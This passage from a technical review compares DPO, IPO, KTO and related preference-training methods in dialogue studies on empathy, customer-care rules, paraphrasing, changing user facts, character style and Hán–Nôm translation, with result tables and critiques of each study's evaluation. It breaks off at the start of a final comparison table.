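For each sample, three crowd workers then compared the DPO model with the SFT model. DPO won 61% of comparisons on emotional sensitivity and lost 22%, and it won 68% on general acceptability and lost 20%. Agreement between workers was moderate to fairly good (kappa between 0.55 and 0.65). Some of this preference could reflect length, because the chosen responses in training were about a quarter longer than the rejected ones.

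In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues replaced DPO with IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. They trained three models of seven to nine billion parameters using both full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices.

Strategy accuracy is an F1 score. For each strategy, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's choices of that strategy that are right, with recall, the share of turns calling for that strategy in which the model chooses it. Macro F1 counts all eight strategies equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common ones. Each cell shows macro F1, then weighted F1.

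| Training | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Gemma, full | Gemma, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 / 38.8 | 29.8 / 38.8 | 19.8 / 28.1 | 19.8 / 28.1 | 31.3 / 44.1 | 31.3 / 44.1 |
| SFT | 30.3 / 37.3 | 31.3 / 39.3 | 21.7 / 31.2 | 21.5 / 29.1 | 32.5 / 46.5 | 31.4 / 43.9 |
| DPO | 33.1 / 39.2 | 34.5 / 41.1 | 28.8 / 34.4 | 23.2 / 32.3 | 35.6 / 48.0 | 35.8 / 52.3 |
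| IPO | 35.5 / 37.7 | 33.0 / 39.4 | 25.1 / 36.5 | 22.7 / 28.8 | 32.0 / 45.3 | 34.2 / 51.6 |
| KTO | 32.6 / 36.6 | 32.8 / 38.2 | 25.6 / 38.4 | 22.9 / 30.8 | 39.7 / 48.9 | 35.9 / 48.5 |
| SimPO | 29.1 / 36.3 | 33.4 / 40.6 | 23.5 / 34.8 | 25.9 / 30.5 | 26.7 / 48.0 | 35.0 / 51.6 |
| ORPO | 30.5 / 33.2 | 31.5 / 39.0 | 22.2 / 35.9 | 22.5 / 28.4 | 34.8 / 48.3 | 32.4 / 48.1 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, DPO is the only preference method that beats SFT on both macro and weighted F1 in all six columns, which doesn't support their conclusion that every preference method outperformed SFT. With full fine-tuning, SimPO has a lower macro F1 than SFT on Llama and Gemma, and IPO has a slightly lower one on Gemma. KTO has a lower weighted F1 than SFT in both Llama columns.

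Averaged over the six columns, macro F1 rose from 28.1 with SFT to 31.8 with DPO, 31.6 with KTO and 30.4 with IPO. The difference between DPO and KTO is negligible, and each scores higher than the other in some columns.

### Strategy bias and overlap

A model can also lean too heavily on a favourite strategy. The usual measure treats each choice as a contest: if the model picks strategy $i$ when the reference conversation used $j$, then $i$ beats $j$. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of such wins. As Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, explain, each strategy's preference $p_i$ starts at 1 and then goes through repeated updates:

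$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j/(p_i+p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i+p_j)}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2}$$

The updates fit a Bradley–Terry model to the strategies. The bias $B$ is the spread of the preferences around their average $\bar p$, with $N$ strategies, so lower is better. Zhao and colleagues report these values:

| Training | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Gemma, full | Gemma, LoRA |
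|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.18 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| SFT | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| DPO | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| IPO | 1.04 | 1.13 | 2.15 | 2.21 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| KTO | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| SimPO | 1.53 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 1.19 |
| ORPO | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 1.24 | 1.30 |

KTO has a lower bias than DPO and IPO in five of the six columns. This is the clearest difference between the three objectives in the study.

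The large improvement over SFT on Llama is less convincing. SFT's bias score of 2.65 is $\sqrt{7}$, the highest possible for eight strategies if their preferences average 1. A model can reach this score if it sometimes picks one strategy wrongly but never misses it when it is right, even if it often uses other strategies. That strategy then wins all its comparisons, and its fitted preference grows without limit, much as a unanimous preference does under DPO. DPO lowered the bias by only 0.07 compared with the untrained Llama model.

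For text quality, the appendix reports ROUGE-L against the reference replies, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Gemma, full | Gemma, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| SFT | 23.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| DPO | 24.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| IPO | 24.2 | 23.6 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
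| KTO | 25.8 | 23.7 | 26.7 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| SimPO | 23.6 | 23.4 | 21.5 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 26.2 |
| ORPO | 26.1 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

DPO scores higher than SFT in every column, the reverse of Tsai and Chen's result. Among DPO, IPO and KTO, KTO has the highest overlap on all three models under full fine-tuning, and DPO has the highest under LoRA. The crowd workers saw only DPO and SFT text, so nobody compared the text of the five preference methods by hand.

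The IPO results are the hardest to interpret. Zhao and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each run, with values from 0.01 to 1 for IPO. If $\beta$ was used as $\tau$, the target margins ranged from 50 down to 0.5, so some IPO runs were set up to change the model far more than others.

### Training strategy and wording separately

Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO works poorly when one response contains both a strategy and its wording. If a reply uses the right strategy but sounds cold, they say, rejecting it also teaches the model to avoid the strategy. They therefore trained one model to choose the strategy and another to write the reply.

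The data came from ESConv, a set of human-written support conversations. The chosen responses were the human replies, and the rejected ones were an SFT model's mistakes, such as using stock phrases or switching to advice before acknowledging feelings. GPT-4.1 mini rated 100 test replies from 1 to 5.

| Model and training | Empathy | Fluency | Helpfulness | BLEU-1 | Strategy bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
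| Qwen, none | 1.89 | 3.55 | 1.38 | 9.8 | 2.17 |
| Qwen, joint SFT | 2.29 | 3.30 | 2.12 | 15.6 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, joint DPO | 2.36 | 3.47 | 2.23 | 16.2 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, separate SFT | 2.40 | 3.93 | 2.11 | 16.7 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, separate DPO | 2.54 | 3.99 | 2.02 | 17.7 | 0.22 |
| Llama, none | 2.36 | 4.35 | 1.76 | 12.4 | 1.03 |
| Llama, joint SFT | 2.22 | 3.31 | 2.06 | 15.8 | 0.26 |
| Llama, joint DPO | 2.41 | 3.41 | 2.28 | 15.2 | 0.28 |
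| Llama, separate SFT | 2.39 | 3.87 | 1.95 | 17.0 | 0.23 |
| Llama, separate DPO | 2.64 | 3.81 | 2.17 | 17.5 | 0.15 |

DPO improved empathy relative to SFT in all four comparisons. Overlap rose on both Qwen and Llama with separate training, but with joint training it rose on Qwen and fell on Llama, even though the same researchers ran the Qwen and Llama experiments on the same conversations.

Three licensed psychology experts compared the separate and joint DPO versions of Llama on 100 samples and preferred the separate version for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. GPT-4.1 mini, however, had rated the joint version slightly more helpful. The experts did not compare DPO with SFT, so the evidence for DPO's advantage over SFT comes from GPT-4.1 mini's ratings.

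The explanation for joint DPO's problems is also incomplete. On Qwen, adding pairs with the right strategy but poor wording raised empathy from 2.34 to 2.53, while strategy bias rose from 0.26 to 0.30. But if both responses in a pair start with the same strategy label, its tokens add the same amount to each log-ratio and cancel out of the margin. The DPO loss then does not directly penalise the strategy, so any harm has to come through parameters that affect both strategy and wording.

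### When people preferred the untrained model

Before fine-tuning, the Llama model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment scored 4.35 for fluency, well above every trained version. Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern with human judges. In *EmPO*, they trained Zephyr-7B on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 short conversations between people, each with an emotion label. The chosen response was the real reply, and the rejected one was a random reply from a conversation with the opposite emotion, so a sad message might be paired with a reply to someone joyful. Such a reply usually differs in topic as well as mood, so a model trained with DPO could learn to tell the two apart by relevance alone.

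Sotolar and colleagues measured empathy with classifiers that compare a model's reply with the human one. The score is the size of the difference, so lower is better. DPO after SFT improved the average from 0.773 to 0.701. All of that improvement came from emotional reactions, where the difference fell from 0.945 to 0.588. DPO did slightly worse than SFT alone on the other two dimensions, exploring and interpreting the speaker's experience.

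The model kept its general knowledge after DPO, with MMLU accuracy at 58.4% compared with 58.5% after SFT. Across 2,540 test replies, the SFT model used 48 different opening words and the DPO model used 256, much closer to the 370 in the human replies. Preference training on varied human text can therefore make a model less formulaic. Sotolar and colleagues left out BLEU and ROUGE because GPT-4 and Claude wrote good replies that scored poorly on them.

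In the human evaluation, people with a background in psychology or social work rated 135 examples on four aspects of empathy. They rated the untrained Zephyr model highest and preferred the models' replies to the human-written ones. The DPO model had therefore scored higher on the automatic measure for getting closer to replies that the raters did not much like.

Length explains part of the untrained model's advantage over DPO. Its replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 63 for DPO. When Sotolar and colleagues told the untrained model to be brief, its replies fell to 75 characters and most of the advantage disappeared. DPO and SFT differed only slightly on all four aspects, and most differences in the study were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

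### Answers for caregivers

Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy by Design*, used DPO to make three models better at answering questions from people who care for relatives with dementia. A language model wrote both answers in each of 1,000 pairs. It was told to write the rejected answer in 200 tokens, with complex terms, prescriptions and a rude, cold tone, and the chosen answer in 100 tokens, with simple language, a friendly tone and no prescriptions. Because the answers differ in tone, length, vocabulary and medical content, it is impossible to tell from these pairs which difference produced the results.

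The table compares each model before and after DPO on 500 test questions. A language model scored empathy and correctness from 0 to 1. Correctness means agreement with a reference answer that another language model wrote from published sources. Reading level is the US school grade needed to follow the text.

| Model | Empathy | Correctness | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.696 → 0.725 | 0.730 → 0.782 | 12.7 → 12.0 |
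| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.522 → 0.720 | 0.522 → 0.720 | 10.4 → 9.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.707 → 0.756 | 0.706 → 0.755 | 11.9 → 9.3 |

Every score in the table improved, as did two further measures of factual agreement, which suggests that DPO can make replies warmer without making them less accurate. However, Mistral's score for formality, which Umucu and colleagues use as a stand-in for politeness, fell from 0.964 to 0.856. The empathy and correctness scores are also suspiciously similar. The DeepSeek model's are identical to three decimal places and Mistral's differ by only 0.001, so either the judge barely distinguished the two qualities or the table contains an error. In the paper's text, Llama's empathy score rises from 0.71 to 0.83, a much larger gain than the table shows.

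Umucu and colleagues report that the SFT model scored between the untrained and DPO models, but they omit its scores, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement required DPO. No caregivers or clinicians assessed the answers.

*LLUMI* (2026) uses human ratings for some of its preference data. After a first round of DPO on a model that helps write mental health support, crowd workers rated its replies to Reddit posts. The ratings were averaged and conflicting cases were removed, which left 675 preference pairs for a second round of DPO. The final evaluation used different posts, so the model could not benefit from having already seen them.

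### Twelve impressions in Japanese

A dialogue can also give the impression that the system has feelings or is easy to talk to. Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, trained two Japanese models, CALM2 and Youri, separately for each of 12 such impressions. They first trained a reward model to predict human scores for whole conversations, and its predictions correlated with those scores at 0.76 to 0.89. Each dialogue model then wrote two replies to the same message, and the reward model selected which one DPO would treat as preferred.

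DPO raised the reward model's score for every impression on both models, by about half a point on an 11-point scale, while PPO barely changed it. For each impression, one person also ranked the replies of the untrained, PPO and DPO versions on 100 items and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5. The table shows the change from the untrained model to DPO for three of the impressions.

| Impression and model | Reward model's score | Human rank (1 is best) | Naturalness |
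|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, CALM2 | 4.77 → 5.17 | 2.19 → 1.44 | 2.39 → 3.14 |
| Empathy, Youri | 4.82 → 5.13 | 1.97 → 1.63 | 1.93 → 1.97 |
| Having a topic to discuss, Youri | 4.75 → 5.23 | 1.77 → 1.36 | 2.13 → 1.77 |
| Ease of conversation, CALM2 | 6.71 → 7.24 | 1.74 → 2.01 | 2.48 → 2.61 |
| Ease of conversation, Youri | 6.60 → 6.96 | 1.73 → 1.90 | 1.97 → 1.68 |

Empathy training worked well on CALM2 and also made its replies more natural. When Youri was trained to show interest in a topic, the rater noticed the change but found the replies less natural. Training for ease of conversation failed on both models, since the reward rose while the human ranking got worse.

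DPO made CALM2 more natural for 11 of the 12 impressions, but Youri for only six. Only one rater scored each set, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

The perplexity results were more favourable. Perplexity fell for all 12 impressions on CALM2 and for nine on Youri, which Yoshida and colleagues take as a sign of fluency. But they calculated it with the untrained model, so the drop may only mean that the replies became more predictable. They also found that the reward model gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes". They ran DPO training for 120 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest training loss, which is a poor guide to text quality.

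### DPO's larger shift and KTO's closeness to SFT

Three of the studies allow a direct comparison with SFT on both behaviour and overlap. The figures for Zhao and colleagues are averages over their six settings, and those for Zhang and colleagues come from joint training.

| Study and measure | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Chen, emotion score | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Tsai and Chen, BLEU-1 against rewrites | 44.5 | 37.7 | 44.5 |
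| Zhao and colleagues, strategy macro F1 | 28.1 | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ROUGE-L | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen empathy | 2.29 | 2.36 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen BLEU-1 | 15.6 | 16.2 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama empathy | 2.22 | 2.41 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama BLEU-1 | 15.8 | 15.2 | not tested |

DPO shifted models further towards the intended behaviour than SFT did in every experiment, though sometimes only slightly. It sometimes raised overlap and sometimes lowered it, so the objective does not always cause the loss seen in Tsai and Chen's experiment. That loss may be partly due to how they built their preference pairs. Doctors wrote all the rejected responses and a language model rewrote all the chosen ones, so DPO could widen the margin by exaggerating the style of the rewrites. In Zhao and colleagues'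 data, GPT-4o mini wrote many of both the chosen and rejected responses, and the pairs differed more in strategy.

Only Tsai and Chen found that KTO stayed close to SFT. On Gemma with full fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues found that KTO raised macro F1 from SFT's 32.5 to 39.7, more than twice DPO's gain. Developers therefore can't assume that KTO will change a model less than DPO.

The choice of baseline also affects how good DPO looks. Crowd workers clearly preferred Zhao and colleagues' DPO model to their SFT model, but they did not see the model before fine-tuning. Sotolar and colleagues included such a model, and it won their comparison. If a developer starts with a capable chat model, DPO may beat SFT only by recovering some of the quality that SFT took away.

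None of these experiments had people compare DPO with IPO or KTO. The closest human evaluation is still the 2024 one by KTO's developers, which covered general conversation.

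## Experiments on rule-following, rewriting, memory and character style

It is easier to check whether a reply breaks a written rule or relies on an outdated fact than whether it would comfort someone. Experiments on these behaviours also included IPO more often than the empathy studies did, but only some had people judge the results.

### Company rules in customer conversations

Garg, Sharma and Singla (2024) made an early comparison of IPO and KTO on dialogue in *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots*. They wanted customer-care chatbots to follow guardrails, the written rules that a company sets for its agents. Under one bank's rules, for example, the agent must begin by acknowledging the customer's concern and must not demand personal data.

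The researchers used GPT-4 to help turn 880 customer conversations into 8,457 training examples. In each example, the chosen response was an agent's message that followed the rules, and the rejected response was a version that clearly broke them. In one example, a customer asks about a monthly fee. The chosen response sympathises and asks what type of account the customer has, while the rejected response offers no sympathy and asks for part of the customer's social security number.

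They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one pass of SFT on the chosen responses, followed by one pass of IPO or KTO. GPT-4 then compared two models' replies and decided whether the first was better, the second was better, both were acceptable or neither was. It did this separately for three qualities:

- Adherence means that the reply breaks none of the rules.
- Naturalness means that the reply fits the context and continues the conversation coherently.
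- The hallucination score concerns whether the reply uses information the model was not given. A higher score is better.

Each row of the table compares two models, with the SFT model's score first and the IPO model's second.

| Comparison | Adherence | Naturalness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of SFT against SFT then IPO | 70.4% → 76.9% | 47.7% → 65.5% | 95.8% → 92.8% |
| Two passes of SFT against SFT then IPO | 69.2% → 74.2% | 50.6% → 64.6% | 94.7% → 91.4% |
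| SFT against SFT then IPO on the model's own weaker replies | 72.3% → 79.4% | 58.1% → 76.4% | 98.2% → 93.3% |

Garg and colleagues call these figures win rates, but the two scores in each comparison add up to more than 100%, so both models must get credit whenever GPT-4 found both replies acceptable. The scores also depend on the opponent, so the same IPO model has 76.9% for adherence in the first row and 74.2% in the second.

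The second row is the fairest comparison because both models trained on the data twice. IPO still led by 5 points on adherence and 14 on naturalness, so extra training alone does not explain its advantage.

The paper describes the hallucination scores as roughly similar, but IPO was worse in all three comparisons. In the last one, the model fell short in 6.7% of comparisons, up from 1.8%. A bank might not accept that increase in return for smoother conversation.

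KTO did worse than IPO, although the paper gives its results only in charts. The settings probably put KTO at a disadvantage. Its learning rate was a quarter of IPO's and a tenth of the starting value that KTO's developers recommend. A batch of eight examples also gives only a rough estimate of KTO's reference point. Garg and colleagues suggest that larger batches might help, and that KTO's advantage is with unpaired data.

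GPT-4 helped build the data, selected the examples for the third experiment and judged all the results, and no people checked its judgements. The study also reports no scores for Mistral before training. SFT used a learning rate 250 times as high as IPO's, so some of IPO's gain in naturalness may be recovery from damage caused by SFT. The study did not test DPO.

### Paraphrases of a requested type

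In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation*, Luebbers (2025) asked models to paraphrase single sentences by making one specific type of change, such as reordering words or replacing a word with a synonym. Judges counted a paraphrase as correct if it made the requested change and kept the meaning.

Luebbers started with a Llama-3.1-8B model already fine-tuned on 5,800 labelled paraphrases through SFT, then applied DPO or IPO using only 333 human-ranked examples, a fifth of which were held back from training. Many of these examples share the same original sentence, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

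A master's student and a doctoral student judged each model's paraphrases of 260 sentences. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.69. They ranked the correct paraphrases from best to worst and put all incorrect ones in last place.

| Model | Correct | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 8% | 6% | 91% |
| SFT | 54% | 33% | 45% |
| SFT then DPO | 57% | 40% | 43% |
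| SFT then IPO | 52% | 34% | 47% |

DPO's accuracy lead over SFT is about eight paraphrases out of 260. If the two sets of results were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would be about −5.5 to +11.5 percentage points. The paper reports a highly significant difference among the four models, but this comes mostly from the untrained model, which scored 8%.

The paper is inconsistent about how much people preferred DPO. Its abstract gives a gain of 7 points over SFT, but its conclusion gives 16. The conclusion matches a figure caption that puts DPO's share of first places at 49%, while the detailed ranking table puts it at 40%. The table's figure fits the rest of the data, because it makes DPO's first, second and third places add up to 58%, close to its accuracy of 57%. With 49%, the row would total well over 100%. The gain is therefore 7 points, with a margin of error of about 8.

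IPO's slightly lower accuracy is weak evidence about the objective. Luebbers chose the settings for both methods partly by looking for the widest margins, which makes little sense for IPO because its loss pushes the margin toward a fixed target. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the target was 2.5. If the software averaged over tokens, as an earlier version of the same library did, that target would equal a summed margin of 50 for two 20-token sentences.

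DPO made a bigger difference in a preliminary test on the older Llama-2-7B, where it raised accuracy from 12% after SFT to 35%. This suggests that a few hundred preference examples can help much more when SFT has failed to teach a task than when it has succeeded.

For 120 of the paraphrases, Luebbers also compared the human rankings with BLEU and ROUGE. All the correlations were below 0.3, so neither metric accounted for more than 9% of the variation in the rankings. (The paper gives a p-value below $10^{-10}$, which is far too small for correlations this weak in a sample of 120.)

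BART, another model in the study, paraphrased a sentence about a minister, Prince Nayef, who denied some reports. After SFT, the model added that Nayef was "interim minister of education", which made its paraphrase invalid. The DPO version was valid, but the two differed by no more than 0.05 on any of the overlap scores. As in the toothache example, the few words that decide whether a sentence is correct have little effect on the score.

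The way the annotators ranked the paraphrases probably weakened the correlations too. They ranked a fluent sentence with the wrong kind of change last, along with nonsense, even if it shared many words with the reference.

### Facts that change during a conversation

In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) tested several kinds of preference training against state inertia, in which a model keeps relying on an earlier fact about the user instead of updating it. For example, a model may recommend a curry to a user who said early in the conversation that they love spicy food, even though they mentioned a stomach ache ten turns later.

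The training data came from Multi-Session Chat, a set of long conversations between people. The chosen response was the human reply at the current turn, and the rejected one was a reply from at least five turns earlier. Liao kept only pairs whose replies were fairly similar in meaning, but an old reply can be similar without contradicting anything the user has since said. Many of the old replies may have been off topic, like the rejected ones in Sotolar and colleagues' empathy data.

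Liao's own method, DZ-TiDPO, changes DPO in two ways. The loss gives recent turns more weight, and the model pays less attention to older ones. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next. In the method's standard form, the weight of a token from $d$ turns ago is multiplied by

$$e^{-0.5\,d/8}$$

before the model rescales all the weights to add up to one. A token from 40 turns ago keeps only about 8% of its original weight. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, is exempt. An adaptive version of the method also adjusts the rate of decay to the similarity between the user's latest message and earlier ones.

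The table shows results for Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Win rates are against the untrained model, and the last three columns compare the model's replies with the human replies on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Win rate | Perplexity | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 21.7 | 0.94 | 10.91 | 73.26 |
| DPO | 44.6% | 52.5 | 0.86 | 11.36 | 73.27 |
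| IPO | 49.1% | 50.5 | 0.83 | 11.04 | 73.24 |
| SimPO | 47.9% | 48.2 | 0.85 | 11.09 | 73.26 |
| LongPO, a method for long texts | 57.8% | 84.3 | – | – | – |
| DZ-TiDPO, standard | 54.9% | 25.4 | 0.49 | 10.81 | 72.58 |
| DZ-TiDPO, adaptive | 59.0% | 25.4 | – | – | – |

Perplexity on the validation conversations more than doubled under both DPO and IPO. After DPO, each token was on average about 2.4 times less likely. The chosen responses were human replies from the same kind of conversation, so this looks like likelihood displacement, which IPO's fixed target did not prevent. Liao instead attributes the increase to the constraint that keeps the model close to its reference model.

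The damage also seems to have been local, since perplexity on questions and answers from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose only from 5.27 to 5.28 after DPO or IPO.

### Low overlap as a sign of success

DZ-TiDPO's BLEU score was about half the untrained model's. The evidence does not support Liao's view that this is a sign of success. Liao argues that a model that corrects an outdated fact will use different words from a reference that contains "conversational fillers or historical echoes".

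The BLEU scores are all extremely low, between 0.49 and 0.94 on a 100-point scale, which means that the models' replies contained almost none of the longer phrases in the human replies. In the Twitter study by Sordoni and colleagues, random replies scored 0.33 and human ones 6.08, although that test used several references. A few stock phrases could account for the whole difference between the models' scores. ROUGE-L fell by only 0.1 and BERTScore by 0.7 between the untrained model and DZ-TiDPO.

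The reference was also the human reply at the current turn, when the speaker already knew about any change. If anything, a model that updated its facts correctly should match that reply more often than one that did not.

BLEU scores also fell for DPO, IPO and SimPO, but all three won less than half of their comparisons with the untrained model. If these win rates leave out ties, as Liao's direct comparisons between methods do, this suggests that lower overlap is not a sign of success. Only DZ-TiDPO combined a lower BLEU score with a higher win rate, and a single case cannot establish a general trade-off. LongPO won more often than the version of DZ-TiDPO that Liao uses to make the argument, but has no BLEU score.

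Overlap can also fall because a reply is worse. In one conversation, a user playing softball with the chatbot asks whether it is left- or right-handed. DZ-TiDPO replies that it has no hands but can offer assistance, which Liao counts as a failure because the model broke character. That answer would probably share few words with a human reply.

Liao describes the win rate in this argument as a human preference, but the judge was another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its instructions covered helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and required it to disqualify any model that invented further turns after its reply. They did not mention outdated facts. The judge would also need the earlier conversation to recognise an outdated fact, but its template had no separate place for that conversation.

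One person checked 100 of the judge's comparisons between DZ-TiDPO and DPO and agreed with 75 of them, for a kappa of 0.61. That person preferred DZ-TiDPO 48 times and DPO 30 times, with 22 ties. This is some evidence that DZ-TiDPO's replies were better, but it does not show that fewer shared words made them better.

Liao's more direct tests of updating are more convincing. In one, a conversation of about 20,000 tokens establishes a habit, such as writing in a particular format, and the user then asks for something different. The untrained model and the IPO model each followed the new instruction in 66.4% of cases, the DPO model in 67.9% and the standard DZ-TiDPO model in 74.3%. In another, a long text repeats a variable's old value about 100 times and gives a new value once, near the end. The DZ-TiDPO model found the new value 78% of the time, compared with 27% for the untrained model.

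A method that favours recent text should do well on these tests, but it may also forget old facts that are still true, such as a patient's allergy. Liao tested this by placing a fact at the start of up to 8,000 tokens of unrelated text, and DZ-TiDPO recalled it in all 15 cases. But each turn was about 1,500 tokens long, so even 8,000 tokens made only about five turns. With so few turns, the old fact kept over 70% of its attention weight. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model would recall an allergy a patient mentioned 40 short turns ago.

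### Speaking in character

A character's style can be harder to define than a rule, because it includes vocabulary, rhythm and attitude. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrites neutral Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. It writes a short plan for the change in style before rewriting each sentence.

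To create rejected responses for DPO, Zhu removed the character's typical words from the prompt and had the SFT model write the sentence again. The result usually kept the meaning but sounded bland. If the two responses in a pair had different plans, the model could learn to tell them apart by the plan instead of learning to write better sentences. Zhu gave both responses the same plan so that the plan cancels out of the DPO margin.

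The table shows automatic scores from 0 to 1. The meaning score measures how similar the rewritten sentence is to the original. The style score comes from a classifier that learned the characters' styles from the same material as the model. Valid style equals the style score when the meaning score is above 0.75 and is zero otherwise.

| Training | Meaning | Style | Valid style |
|---|---|---|---|
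| SFT with plans | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 |
| Then ordinary DPO | 0.860 | 0.731 | 0.610 |
| Then DPO with shared plans | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 |

Ordinary DPO learned to rank every pair correctly within 60 steps, and its reward margin grew from 0.26 to 3.26, but valid style did not improve. Sharing the plans preserved more meaning with the same gain in style.

Even with shared plans, the benefit of DPO depends on how much change in meaning a developer will accept. If the minimum meaning score is 0.60, DPO raises valid style by 0.064. The gain falls to 0.022 at a minimum of 0.75 and to 0.006 at 0.80. DPO made the characters more recognisable mainly in sentences whose meaning differed more from the original.

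The reward of the chosen responses fell throughout DPO training, although the margin stayed positive. Zhu attributes this to the chosen and rejected sentences sharing many words, so that lowering the probability of a rejected sentence also lowers that of the chosen one. Zhu stopped training at step 150 to limit the fall.

Five people who knew the characters then rated 450 rewritten sentences from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. They judged whether each sentence kept the original meaning, sounded natural for the character, and could be used in a role-playing application.

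| System | Meaning | Naturalness | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's DPO model | 4.41 | 2.83 | 2.93 |
| Qwen with ordinary SFT | 4.47 | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| GLM-4.7, a much larger model, with examples in the prompt | 3.24 | 3.02 | 2.81 |

Zhu's DPO model kept nearly as much meaning as the ordinary SFT model and sounded slightly more natural. But it also received plans and some style information that the ordinary SFT model did not, and nobody rated Zhu's own SFT model, so the ratings can't show how much DPO contributed. Agreement among the raters was only moderate, and neither of the small models reached the middle of the scale for naturalness.

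In one test sentence, a character called Zhongli announces a quiet weekend of training. The ordinary SFT model repeats it almost word for word. The DPO model adds a phrase meaning "merely", which suits Zhongli's restrained manner. GLM-4.7 adds alchemy and a contract, neither of which is in the original. A measure of similarity to the original would score the near-copy highest, although that version hardly attempts the task.

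The model judge, again from DeepSeek, rated the small ordinary SFT model well above the small DPO model for consistency with the character, at 3.80 against 3.14, whereas people found the DPO model more natural. The two criteria are not identical, but both concern whether the sentence suits the character. The judge did rate the DPO model above Zhu's own SFT model, which scored 2.79.

### When overlap and the training target agree

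Overlap results are much more favourable in translation. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (Vo, Nguyen and Ha, 2026) studies models that translate images of old manuscripts into modern Vietnamese. The manuscripts use Hán–Nôm, a character-based script that Vietnamese writers used before the Latin alphabet. The chosen response was a human-verified translation, and the rejected one was a version of it altered with synonyms, deletions, reordered words or mistranslations.

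All the methods started from the same SFT model, which was built on a small translation model with about 60 million parameters. The table shows BLEU from 0 to 100 and semantic similarity from 0 to 1.

| Training | BLEU | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.9 | 0.819 |
| SFT then DPO | 65.4 | 0.899 |
| SFT then KTO | 64.6 | 0.875 |
| SFT then PPO | 64.9 | 0.889 |

DPO and KTO both raised BLEU by about 14 points. They differed by less than one point, and Vo and colleagues treat such small differences only as trends.

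Some of the improvement over SFT may come from extra training. Each method made one pass through the data, so the DPO and KTO models saw the verified translations again after SFT had already used them. A second pass of SFT, like the one in the customer-care study, would have shown how much this mattered. The paper also mentions that the reward model may have helped select outputs for DPO and KTO, which could raise their scores regardless of the objective.

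Some of the other scores are inconsistent. DPO's recall was 0.727, so at least 27% of the reference words were missing from its output. Each missing word needs at least one correction, and the word error rate is the number of corrections divided by the length of the reference, so it should be at least 27%. The paper reports 12.6%. The two measures may have split the text into words differently, but the paper defines them in the same way. No human evaluators compared the systems' translations.

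Even so, a rise in BLEU is what this training should produce, because the altered translations contain the kinds of difference that BLEU penalises. Suppose a reference has ten different words and a rejected translation replaces the fifth with a synonym. The shares of matching n-grams are then 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and BLEU falls from 100 to

$$100 \times \Big(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{3}{7}\Big)^{1/4} \approx 66$$

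Because BLEU measures overlap with the original wording, a model that learns to prefer that wording also learns to score well, even if the synonym was equally good. In this experiment, BLEU largely measures the behaviour that training targeted, so it isn't an independent check on text quality.

However, it isn't enough for the reference to resemble the chosen responses. The table shows the translation result alongside DPO's results in two dialogue studies. Tsai and Chen counted only single words. The starting score is for SFT, except in Liao's study, where it is for the untrained model.

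| Study and reference text | Role of such text in training | BLEU before or without DPO | BLEU with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
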